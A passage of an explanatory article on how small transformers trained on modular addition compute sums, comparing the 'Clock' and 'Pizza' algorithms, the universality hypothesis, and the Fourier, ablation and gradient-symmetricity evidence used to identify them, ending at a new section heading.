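# Clock, Pizza and Other Algorithms That Neural Networks Learn for Modular Arithmetic

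## What does it mean for a network to add numbers on a circle?

The Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms that researchers have described in small neural networks trained on modular addition. Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has modulus 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In general, the modular sum c of two numbers a and b is the remainder when a + b is divided by the modulus p, and a, b and c all lie between 0 and p − 1. (The 12 on a clock face is therefore a 0.) Small networks learn the task to perfect accuracy, but researchers disagree about how the networks do it. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity.

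Modular addition doesn't require a neural network, but it makes a good test case because there are only p² input pairs, or 3,481 for p = 59 and 12,769 for p = 113, two moduli that recur in this research. Researchers can therefore run every possible input instead of sampling. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, for example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30% of the pairs for p = 113 and tested it on all the rest. The mathematics is also fully known. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a cyclic group under modular addition, and standard theory lists every way of representing such a group by rotations. Researchers who find periodic patterns inside a network can compare them with this complete list.

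Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave their networks the numbers as bare symbols, and later work has done the same, so nothing in the input marks 7 as the successor of 6. Even the full addition table does not settle the order, because the numbers can be renamed in many ways that keep every equation true. Multiplying every number by 5, for example, turns a + b = c into 5a + 5b = 5c, which still holds. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, counted 12,656 such renamings for p = 113. So if a trained network has its numbers arranged in a circle, training produced that arrangement, and the addition table alone does not favor one such circle over another.

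### The parts of the network

Most of the networks are one-layer transformers, simplified versions of the architecture behind language models. The first part is the embedding, a table with one vector (typically a list of 128 adjustable values) for each number from 0 to p − 1. Attention then takes a weighted sum of the vectors for a and b. In an ordinary transformer the weights depend on a and b, which makes attention a natural place to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. With uniform attention, the experimenter fixes the weights to be equal, so the network just adds the two vectors.

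The merged vector goes to a layer of neurons, 512 of them in the standard set-up. Each neuron takes its own weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a one-layer network with uniform attention, ReLU is the only step between embedding and output that does more than take weighted sums. An output table then converts the neurons' activity into p logits, one score for each candidate answer c, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Transformers also have skip connections, which carry a vector past a stage unchanged. Nanda and colleagues found that they could delete the skip connection around the ReLU layer without losing accuracy, but not the one around attention.

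### Circles and frequencies

In many of these networks, training fills the embedding table with circles. A circular embedding of frequency k places the number t at the point

(cos(w_k t), sin(w_k t)), where w_k = 2πk/p,

so that each step from t to t + 1 covers k/p of a full turn. With p = 7 there are three different circles:

| Frequency k | Step from t to t + 1 | Order of the numbers around the circle |
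|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 of a turn | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2/7 of a turn | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 |
| 3 | 3/7 of a turn | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 |

For p = 7, frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, which leaves three distinct frequencies. Similarly, p = 59 has 29 and p = 113 has 56.

On any of these circles, adding b to a means rotating the point for a by the angle w_k b. The sum wraps around modulo p automatically, because p steps make exactly k whole turns and end where they began. For example, with p = 7 and k = 2, the number 5 sits at 10/7 of a turn. Adding 4 rotates it by another 8/7, which makes 18/7, or two whole turns and 4/7. The number at 4/7 of a turn is 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

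McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that, for modulus p, a circle of frequency k has p/gcd(k, p) distinct positions, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If p is prime, the gcd is 1 for every k from 1 to p − 1, so each number has its own position. On a 12-hour clock with k = 3, there are only four positions, and 0, 4 and 8 share one of them, so that circle alone cannot separate them.

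Trained networks usually use several circles at once. One is enough in principle, but the margin for error can be tiny. Suppose that each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the right answer. Nanda and colleagues work through the case p = 113 with frequency k = 14, where a candidate that is wrong by 8 sits 8 × 14 = 112 positions from the right answer, one short of a full turn. The two are therefore adjacent on the circle, and the wrong candidate scores 0.998 against a perfect 1. On the circle with k = 35, the same candidate is almost opposite the right answer and scores −0.990, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the right answer. A candidate wrong by 16 still scores high on both circles (0.994 and 0.961), and a third frequency is needed to lower its total.

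### How researchers see the circles

Principal component analysis can reveal a circle that is hard to see in the raw numbers of a table with 128 columns. It treats the table's p rows as points in 128-dimensional space and finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A circle spreads equally in two directions, so if one circle dominates, it appears in a plot of the first two components, and a smaller circle appears in the third and fourth. The method assumes nothing about periodicity, so a ring in the plot is fairly strong evidence of a circle. But because it ranks directions only by spread, it can blend two circles of equal size.

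The discrete Fourier transform detects periodic patterns in the table. Each column, read from t = 0 to t = p − 1, is a list of p values, which the transform rewrites as a sum of cosine and sine waves, each with a whole number of cycles. It gives the size of each wave, so a circle of frequency k appears as a spike at k. Nanda and colleagues found spikes at six of the 56 possible frequencies in their network, and later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The transform also works on a neuron's activity or a logit, but these depend on both inputs, so researchers apply it along a and b together.

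Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, combined the two tools in a score they call circularity. They took the first four principal components of an embedding and measured how much of each a single wave could account for, with 1 as a perfect fit. They counted a network as circular if it scored at least 0.995, and only about 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy did. This threshold is strict enough that a network with blended circles would fail it, but it means that their findings about circular algorithms describe a minority of the networks they trained.

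### From one network to its relatives

Power and colleagues drew attention to these tasks by reporting that a network can memorize its training examples early but start answering unseen ones correctly only much later, in one case after about a thousand times as many training steps. They named this delay "grokking". One of their plots for modular addition already showed a circle. To explain the delay, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one transformer in detail. They concluded that it places a and b on circles and adds the two angles, a procedure now known as the Clock. They got the same result with four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

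Zhong and colleagues then trained two close relatives of that transformer for p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with uniform attention. Both learned the task and formed circular embeddings. The version with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. The version with uniform attention did not, and they attributed to it a different procedure, the Pizza, which averages the two input points and so works inside the circle. A circular embedding therefore does not by itself show how the network uses the circle.

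The result mattered beyond arithmetic because of the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity that stands for some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence, such as curve detectors found in four different image-recognition networks, anecdotal. They argued that if universality holds, researchers can catalogue mechanisms once, in a kind of periodic table, but if it mostly fails, researchers will have to pick a few important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

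Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that networks share common principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Their experiments, on a family of tasks that includes modular addition, supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. For example, the transformers trained by Nanda and colleagues used different frequencies. One used the five listed above, another used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and a third used 40, 44 and 53.

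There was already evidence against strong universality before anyone had described the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues then cast doubt on a weaker claim that had still seemed safe, that networks learn the same procedure and differ only in their frequencies. If a change in attention is enough to produce a different procedure on the same training data, reverse-engineering one network reveals little about similar ones. McCracken and colleagues write that by this point the universality hypothesis "appeared untenable". In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) call the result "seemingly" a counterexample and raise the concern that language models might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task. There is some evidence of variety in language models too. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how models of 1.7 to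 9 billion parameters judge which number is larger, and reports one consistent circuit within the Qwen family but qualitatively different ones in other families.

### Three senses of "same algorithm"

Whether the Pizza is a counterexample depends on what counts as a different mechanism. A common starting point is the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the representations and steps that achieve it, and the physical or software medium that carries them out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies these levels to neural networks. Saying that two networks use the "same algorithm" can mean that they match at any of these levels.

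At the level of the goal, two networks are the same if they compute the same input-output function. Any two networks that answer all 3,481 sums correctly meet this standard, so it doesn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The standard is stricter if "output" means all the logits rather than just the top-scoring answer, because two networks can give the same answers while their confidence varies differently across inputs.

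At the level of steps, two programs are the same if they follow the same abstract procedure. Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list, but they are different algorithms, as Yanofsky notes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting near ones before far ones. It is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a queue or a linked list.

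In the strictest sense, two networks are the same only if they have the same weights and neurons, or at least the same frequencies. Two training runs that start from different random weights will rarely produce networks with even the same frequencies.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule can capture the middle sense. Their example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can use either division with remainder or repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm. On a very simple machine that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same. The answer depends on how much detail the description includes.

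Sun and Toneva (2026) nevertheless propose a workable test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*: two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To try it, they hand-coded six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, each in a different way, and two count. They made 100 variants of each and compared the variants' internal representations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting methods. Experiments can therefore measure whether networks follow the same steps, though the answer may be a matter of degree.

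The dispute over modular addition is mostly at this middle level. Zhong and colleagues treat adding angles and averaging points as different steps, while McCracken and colleagues count both as implementations of one more abstract algorithm. The disagreement is partly about how much detail to include, as in the example of Euclid's method. The rest is empirical, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also deny that trained networks add angles the way the Clock requires.

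## How do the Clock and the Pizza each compute a modular sum?

The Clock and the Pizza both place a and b on a circle, compute a point from them, and score each candidate answer c by comparing that point with c's position on the circle. The Clock finds the point by adding the angles of a and b, which keeps it on the circle. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint of a and b, which lies inside the circle.

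The sum 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock can illustrate both algorithms. With p = 12 and k = 1, w_k is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, 3 is at 90°, and the correct answer, 1, is at 30°.

### The Clock adds angles

Nanda and colleagues called this algorithm "Fourier multiplication", and Zhong and colleagues gave it the name Clock. It starts with the circular embedding, which places a at the angle x = w_k a and b at the angle y = w_k b. The network now has the coordinates of two points but not their angles, so it can't simply add one angle to the other. It has to find the coordinates of the point at angle x + y, which is w_k(a + b), and the addition formulas of trigonometry give them:

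cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y

In the example, 10 is the point (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is the point (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is the same direction as 300° + 90° = 390°.

The last step scores the candidates. For each c, the network multiplies the matching coordinates of the new point and of c's point, and adds the two results (a dot product):

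logit(c) = cos(w_k(a + b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b))·sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is 1 if c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate, provided the circle gives each number its own position, as it does when p is prime. In the example, the correct answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. Each score is a weighted sum, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each candidate and the output table can store them.

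The middle step is harder, because no weighted sum of the two embeddings can do it. If a total is the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b, changing a from 0 to 6 changes the total by the same amount whatever b is. But on the 12-hour clock, that change takes the first coordinate of the answer from 1 to −1 if b = 0, and from −1 to 1 if b = 6. So the effect of a has to depend on b somewhere in the network. The Clock does this by computing four products, each multiplying one coordinate of a by one coordinate of b.

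### Where the multiplication happens

Published accounts differ on which part of the network computes these products. Zhong and colleagues attribute them to attention, and call its ability to multiply crucial to the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues attribute them to attention and the ReLU layer together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the Clock as an algorithm whose ReLU layer multiplies its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state the requirement more loosely, saying that a Clock needs second-order interactions and giving attention as one example of how to get them.

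In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, attention consists of four heads, units that each take their own weighted sum of the inputs. A head gives a some weight A and gives b practically all of the remaining 1 − A. If v(t) is the vector that the head takes from the number t, its output is

A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b) = (v(a) + v(b))/2 + (A − 0.5)·(v(a) − v(b)).

The first part is a plain average. The second is a product, and what it contains depends on A. In one head, which worked on the circle with k = 52, Nanda and colleagues found that A was close to 0.5 + 0.29·(cos x − cos y), apart from a small sine term. Where v(t) contains sin(w_k t), the second part is then a multiple of

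(cos x − cos y)·(sin x − sin y).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two involve only a or only b, and the other two add up to −sin(x + y), which is the Clock's second coordinate with its sign reversed.

Two of the four heads multiplied this way, one at frequency 52 and the other at 35. In the remaining two, the variations in A canceled out, so together they just amplified all five circles. The products for the other three frequencies (14, 41 and 42) must therefore come from the ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues note that the original analysis never explained how the neurons produce them. If ReLU neurons can multiply well enough, a network with fixed attention weights could still use the Clock rather than the Pizza.

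### The Pizza averages points

The Pizza starts with an operation that any network can do. Uniform attention already adds the two embedding vectors, and an average is the same thing at half the size. In terms of the angles x and y, the midpoint of a and b has the coordinates

((cos x + cos y)/2, (sin x + sin y)/2).

Two more standard formulas simplify this: cos x + cos y = 2·cos((x − y)/2)·cos((x + y)/2), and sin x + sin y = 2·cos((x − y)/2)·sin((x + y)/2). Both contain cos((x − y)/2), so it comes out in front:

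midpoint = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The number in front depends only on the difference. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the center, and if it is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from the one in brackets.

For 10 and 3, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.067), which lies 0.259 from the center at an angle of 15°. The formula gives the same point. Half of 390° is 195°, and the number in front is cos 105° = −0.259, whose minus sign reverses the direction from 195° to 15°.

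If the sum stays the same while the difference changes, the direction also stays the same, so the midpoint moves along a straight line through the center. Pairs whose ordinary sums differ by 12 share a line on the 12-hour clock, because adding 12 to the sum turns the direction by exactly half a turn. Each of the 12 lines therefore corresponds to one answer. The points nearest to a given line form two slices on opposite sides of the center, which makes 24 slices, or 2p for a general modulus p. The Pizza algorithm is named after these slices.

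The midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on a line through the circle's center, so their angles can differ by 180°. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies at 15° and that of 6 and 7 at 195°, although both pairs sum to 1 (mod 12). Doubling the angle removes this difference. Twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is also 30°, the position of 1 on the circle.

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock: angle of the sum | Pizza: midpoint | Distance from center | Midpoint's angle, doubled |
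|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 30° | (0.933, 0.250) | 0.966 | 30° |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 30° | (−0.933, −0.250) | 0.966 | 30° |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 30° | (0.250, 0.067) | 0.259 | 30° |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |

A network could also read the slices without doubling, by measuring how well the midpoint lines up with each candidate's line in either direction. It would take the absolute value of the midpoint's dot product with (cos(w_k c/2), sin(w_k c/2)), which gives a different logit, |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|·|cos(w_k(a + b − c)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues mention this option but say it is not common in trained networks. One likely reason is that it needs a separate absolute value for each candidate, or 59 per circle when p = 59, whereas doubling produces just two coordinates that serve all the candidates.

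### Doubling an angle with absolute values

Write the midpoint as r·(cos t, sin t), where r is its distance from the center and t its angle. The network needs r·(cos 2t, sin 2t). No weighted sum can turn the first into the second, but Zhong and colleagues give a simple approximation for the first coordinate:

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45°. Between those angles they differ by at most about 0.17 (near t = 20°, for example). Turning the axes by 45° gives the matching approximation for the second coordinate, sin 2t ≈ |cos(t − 45°)| − |sin(t − 45°)|.

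A ReLU layer can compute absolute values exactly, using two neurons for each, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of the two coordinates takes two absolute values, so eight neurons are enough for one circle. This works for any positive distance r, because multiplying a point by a positive number multiplies all of these absolute values by the same number.

For 10 + 3, the first coordinate is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, whereas exact doubling would give 0.224. The second is 0.095 instead of 0.129. The resulting point lies at 27.4° rather than 30°, which is still much closer to 1 than to any other number.

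This method gets the direction wrong by up to 3.2°. That doesn't matter on a 12-hour clock, where neighboring numbers are 30° apart. With p = 59 they are only 6.1° apart, so an error of 3.2°, just over half that gap, shifts some sums to the next number. The eight-neuron version therefore shows that absolute values can approximately double the angle, but it is not accurate enough to be a good design for a whole network. Trained ReLU layers use many more neurons per circle and double the angle more accurately, in a way that Yip and colleagues compare to numerical integration.

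The Pizza then scores the candidates exactly as the Clock does, with a dot product. If the doubling is exact, the result is

logit(c) = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The first factor is r, the midpoint's distance from the center, which doesn't change when the angle is doubled. It appears as an absolute value because a distance can't be negative. The second factor is the Clock's logit. For 10 + 3, the Pizza's logit is 0.259 for the right answer and 0.224 for its neighbors, a lead of 0.035, compared with 0.134 for the Clock.

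Zhong and colleagues see the nonlinear operation as the key difference between the algorithms. The Clock uses multiplication, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which a ReLU layer can easily compute. They therefore expected networks with no built-in tendency to multiply to be more likely to learn the Pizza.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, though. Suppose that the neurons squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and that the network subtracted the square of the midpoint's second coordinate from the square of its first. The result would be

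cos(w_k(a + b))/2 + cos(2w_k a)/4 + cos(2w_k b)/4.

The first term is half of the Clock's first coordinate, and each of the others depends on only one input. So a network that averages first and squares afterwards computes the Clock's products, plus the single-input terms. Like a square, a ReLU bends a straight line upward, and a layer with many ReLU neurons can approximate a square over a limited range. Whether a network is "multiplying" may therefore depend on how closely one looks at its neurons.

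### Pairs that meet in the middle

The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the Pizza. The numbers 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other on the 12-hour clock, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The right answers are 8 and 10, but the later steps receive the point (0, 0) in both cases and so produce the same output for both. Zhong and colleagues call such pairs the algorithm's "Achilles' heel". The 12-hour clock has six of these pairs, each with a different right answer, and the formula gives every candidate a logit of 0 for all six pairs.

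The Clock handles these pairs as well as any others. It adds 30° and 210° to get 240°, the position of 8, and adds 60° and 240° to get 300°, the position of 10. Since cos² + sin² = 1 for every angle, its final point always lies at distance 1 from the center, so in the ideal Clock the right answer gets the same logit for all inputs.

Adding more circles would not let a pure Pizza compute 1 + 7 on a 12-hour clock. On any circle with an odd frequency, 1 and 7 are again opposite, so they give no signal. On a circle with an even frequency, they fall on the same spot and give a strong signal, but the correct answer, 8, also falls on the same spot as 2, so that circle cannot distinguish between them. The same argument applies to every even modulus.

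With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle. The pairs nearest to opposite are 29 or 30 positions apart, and for them the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| falls to about 0.027. For each circle, 118 of the 3,481 possible inputs have a factor this small. In principle the network can still get them right, because the factor shrinks all the candidates' scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

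In a Pizza, the right answer's lead over the wrong ones can be tiny. On a single circle with p = 59, a Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers cos 6.1° = 0.9943, a lead of 0.0057. For the weakest pairs, the Pizza reduces this lead to 0.00015. A slight inaccuracy in the doubling, or interference from the rest of the network, could easily erase it.

### Why the factor is hard to avoid

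One might suspect that the factor comes from the particular way in which the Pizza doubles its angle, and that a cleverer arrangement of neurons would get rid of it. A short result by Zhong and colleagues, their Lemma A.1, shows that the problem starts earlier. With x and y again standing for the angles of a and b, take any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that keeps its value when x and y trade places. The lemma says that this sum always has the form

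cos((x − y)/2) · g(x + y)

for some function g. The proof takes two lines. If x and y can trade places, then cos x and cos y must have the same weight, say A, and sin x and sin y must have the same weight, say B. The sum is therefore A(cos x + cos y) + B(sin x + sin y), and the formulas used for the midpoint turn it into cos((x − y)/2) times 2A·cos((x + y)/2) + 2B·sin((x + y)/2).

Uniform attention creates this kind of symmetry because it weights both inputs equally (leaving aside the skip connection around it). If a neuron uses only one circle and adds no constant, its input has the form in the lemma. ReLU does not remove the factor either. Scaling a neuron's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, and a negative factor only reverses the sign of g before the ReLU acts. Every such neuron's output is therefore proportional to |cos((x − y)/2)|, and the output table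 can only add these outputs up. However many neurons the network uses, that circle's contribution is zero for exact opposites and stays small for near-opposites.

For this reason, Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza by the factor in its logits rather than by a particular circuit. This definition is fairly broad, since two networks could double the angle in quite different ways and both count as Pizzas.

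A network with uniform attention could avoid the factor by breaking one of the lemma's conditions. Its neurons could add a constant before the ReLU, weight the two inputs differently, or use a second circle. Yip and colleagues find that trained neurons usually include a component from a circle with twice the frequency, which is strong for the pairs on which the first circle is weak.

### What several circles add

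Both kinds of network add up the logits from several circles, which widens the right answer's lead over the other answers. For the Clock, even a few circles widen it a lot. Zhong and colleagues found frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one of their networks with uniform attention. An ideal Clock with p = 59 that weighted these three circles equally would give the right answer a total logit of 3 and the next-highest answers 1.94, for every pair of inputs. The lead would be 1.06, compared with 0.0057 on one circle.

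The Pizza gets the same benefit and a second one, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are generally not so on the others. Its total is

logit(c) = Σ_k |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over the network's frequencies. Each circle in effect casts a vote, and the weight of the vote depends on how far apart a and b are on that circle.

For 30 + 4 = 34 with the same three frequencies, the weight is only 0.027 on the circle with k = 17, where 30 and 4 are as close to opposite as they can be. The weight is 0.53 on the circle with k = 3 and 0.34 on the one with k = 44. The right answer gets a total of 0.90, and the next-highest answers, 14 and 54, get 0.82 each. That lead of about 0.07 is about 500 times what the k = 17 circle would provide alone.

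This lead is still much smaller than the Clock's lead of 1.06 on the same sum. When the two inputs are equal, as in 17 + 17 = 34, all three weights are 1 and the Pizza's logits match the Clock's exactly. Adding circles can therefore make an ideal Pizza reliable on every input when p = 59, but its confidence still varies with a − b, unlike the Clock's.

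## How was each algorithm identified in a trained network?

The evidence for the Clock comes mainly from Nanda and colleagues' close study of one network. They fitted formulas to its weights and activity, then altered the network to check that it relied on the patterns they had found. The evidence for the Pizza comes from tests that gave different results for Zhong and colleagues' two networks, one with uniform attention and one with ordinary attention.

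### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 passes with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but it needed about 10,000 passes to get nearly all the other pairs right.

Periodic patterns appeared at every stage of the network, from the embedding through the attention weights and the neurons to the logits. A Fourier transform of the logits over both a and b has thousands of components, but only 20 were sizable, four for each of the network's five main frequencies. With x = w_k a and y = w_k b as before, these four are cos x cos y, cos x sin y, sin x cos y and sin x sin y, which are exactly the products that the Clock needs.

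More specific evidence came from the weights after the ReLU layer, which form a table connecting each of the 512 neurons to each of the 113 candidates. Nanda and colleagues could rebuild this table from just ten patterns, the waves cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) for the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of the table's overall size. Each pattern goes with one weighted sum of the neurons. In a Clock, the sum that goes with cos(w_k c) should be a multiple of cos(x + y), which equals cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y, so the weights on the two products should be equal in size and opposite in sign. For k = 14, the measured weights were 44.6 and −43.6. For each of the ten sums, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance.

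They then fitted the logits themselves with the formula

logit(c) = Σ_k A_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which has one adjustable number A_k for each of the five frequencies. These five numbers explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

Nobody had described the Pizza at the time, so there was no other formula to try. The 95% fit still rules out a pure Pizza, because a Pizza's logits equal a Clock's logits multiplied by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. Over all pairs (a, b), this factor averages about 2/π and its square averages 1/2. The Clock formula can therefore explain at most (2/π)²/(1/2), or about 81%, of the variance in an ideal Pizza's logits.

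A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the fitted pattern. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the network (ablation) and measured the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
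| Keep only the waves in a + b from those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the output weights | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten patterns in the output weights | 5.27 |

Deleting the ten patterns made the network worse than guessing, whereas deleting everything else halved its loss. In the four other networks, which differed only in their starting weights, deleting the main frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all other frequencies lowered it.

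Ablation also helped explain grokking, the delay between memorizing the training pairs and answering new ones. At many points during training, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized those pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies increased the loss more and more. Performance on unseen pairs improved only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the memorized answers. The circular mechanism therefore formed gradually, well before it visibly affected test accuracy.

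### What this evidence left open

Yip and colleagues note that this analysis treats the ReLU layer as a "black box", with known inputs and outputs but unexplained workings. The analysis did include individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Such a polynomial can contain terms like cos x and cos x·cos y, but no products of three. This fit doesn't show whether the multiplication happened in attention, as in the Clock, or in the neurons. Even if a neuron received only cos x + cos y, as in a Pizza, a polynomial of this kind would explain more than 95% of the variance of its output, ReLU(cos x + cos y), because the bend in the ReLU creates something close to a product.

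The fit to the logits has a similar limitation, because a network can produce logits much like a Clock's without multiplying in its attention. Yip and colleagues studied a network for p = 59 with uniform attention, which cannot multiply. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained 98%, more than it did in the original Clock network. They attribute this to additional waves of twice the main frequency.

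Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They concluded that every network that learned the task with weight decay used some version of the same algorithm, but the evidence was weaker for some networks than for others. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the Clock formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, which is less than it would explain in a network that used an ideal Pizza algorithm.

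### Models A and B

Zhong and colleagues called the network with uniform attention Model A and the one with ordinary attention Model B. They trained both for 20,000 passes over 80% of the pairs, with p = 59.

Both scored about 0.998 for circularity, so the evidence that Model A is a Pizza and Model B a Clock comes from later stages of the computation. (One sentence in Zhong and colleagues' paper swaps the two labels.)

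### Gradient symmetricity

One test examines how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to a's embedding vector, E_a, lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of that vector changes. There is a corresponding gradient for E_b. Gradient symmetricity measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction:

gradient symmetricity = average over triples (a, b, c) of sim(∂logit(c)/∂E_a, ∂logit(c)/∂E_b)

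Here sim(u, v) = u·v/(|u||v|) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The candidate c can be any number, not just the right answer. To save time, Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples.

For the Clock, write the points for a, b and c on one circle as (a₁, a₂), (b₁, b₂) and (c₁, c₂). The logit is

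logit(c) = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)c₁ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)c₂.

Differentiating with respect to each input's coordinates gives

gradient for a = (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂, b₁c₂ − b₂c₁)

gradient for b = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂, a₁c₂ − a₂c₁).

The gradient for each input depends on the position of the other. If x, y and z are the angles of a, b and c, the gradient for a points at the angle z − y and the gradient for b at z − x. The angle between them is x − y, so their cosine similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)). This is 1 when a and b are equal, close to −1 when they are nearly opposite on the circle, and 0 on average over all pairs. An ideal Clock therefore has a gradient symmetricity of 0, however many circles it uses.

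For the Pizza, the logit depends on the two embeddings only through their sum:

logit(c) = F(E_a + E_b)

A small change to E_a has the same effect on the sum as the same change to E_b, so the two gradients are identical and an ideal Pizza scores 1.

Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Zhong and colleagues took Model A's result as evidence that it does not use the Clock.

But the argument for the Pizza's score holds for any function F, whether or not it involves midpoints, absolute values or doubled angles. Uniform attention passes on only the sum of the embeddings, so the later layers would give symmetric gradients whatever they computed. The one exception in Model A is the skip connection around attention, which adds b's vector a second time because the network produces its answer at b's position. The score of 99.37% shows that this extra copy of b matters little, but otherwise it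 mostly reflects the architecture.

A network can even produce a Clock's logits exactly and still score 1. With uniform attention and neurons that square their inputs, it gets the Clock's products plus some single-input terms, as the previous section showed. If it also has a circle of frequency 2k, it can use that circle to cancel the extra terms. Symmetric gradients therefore rule out the Clock only if "Clock" means a network that multiplies a's coordinates by b's while they are still separate, rather than any network that produces the same logits, including from the sum.

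The test is more informative for Model B, because ordinary attention does not determine the score. Zhong and colleagues later found a wider transformer with ordinary attention that scored 0.995. Model B's much lower score shows that it does not simply add its inputs and work from the sum.

Its score is also well above the ideal Clock's 0. With 100 random triples, chance would typically shift an ideal Clock's score by only 0.04 to 0.07. The gap may be there because each attention head passes on a plain average of its inputs as well as a product, and the average responds equally to a and b.

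A low score also doesn't prove that a network multiplies. For example, a neuron could receive cos(x + 40°) + cos(y + 100°), which rotates the two inputs by different amounts and adds them, without multiplying a by b before the ReLU. Its gradients with respect to a and b would still point in different directions.

### Distance irrelevance

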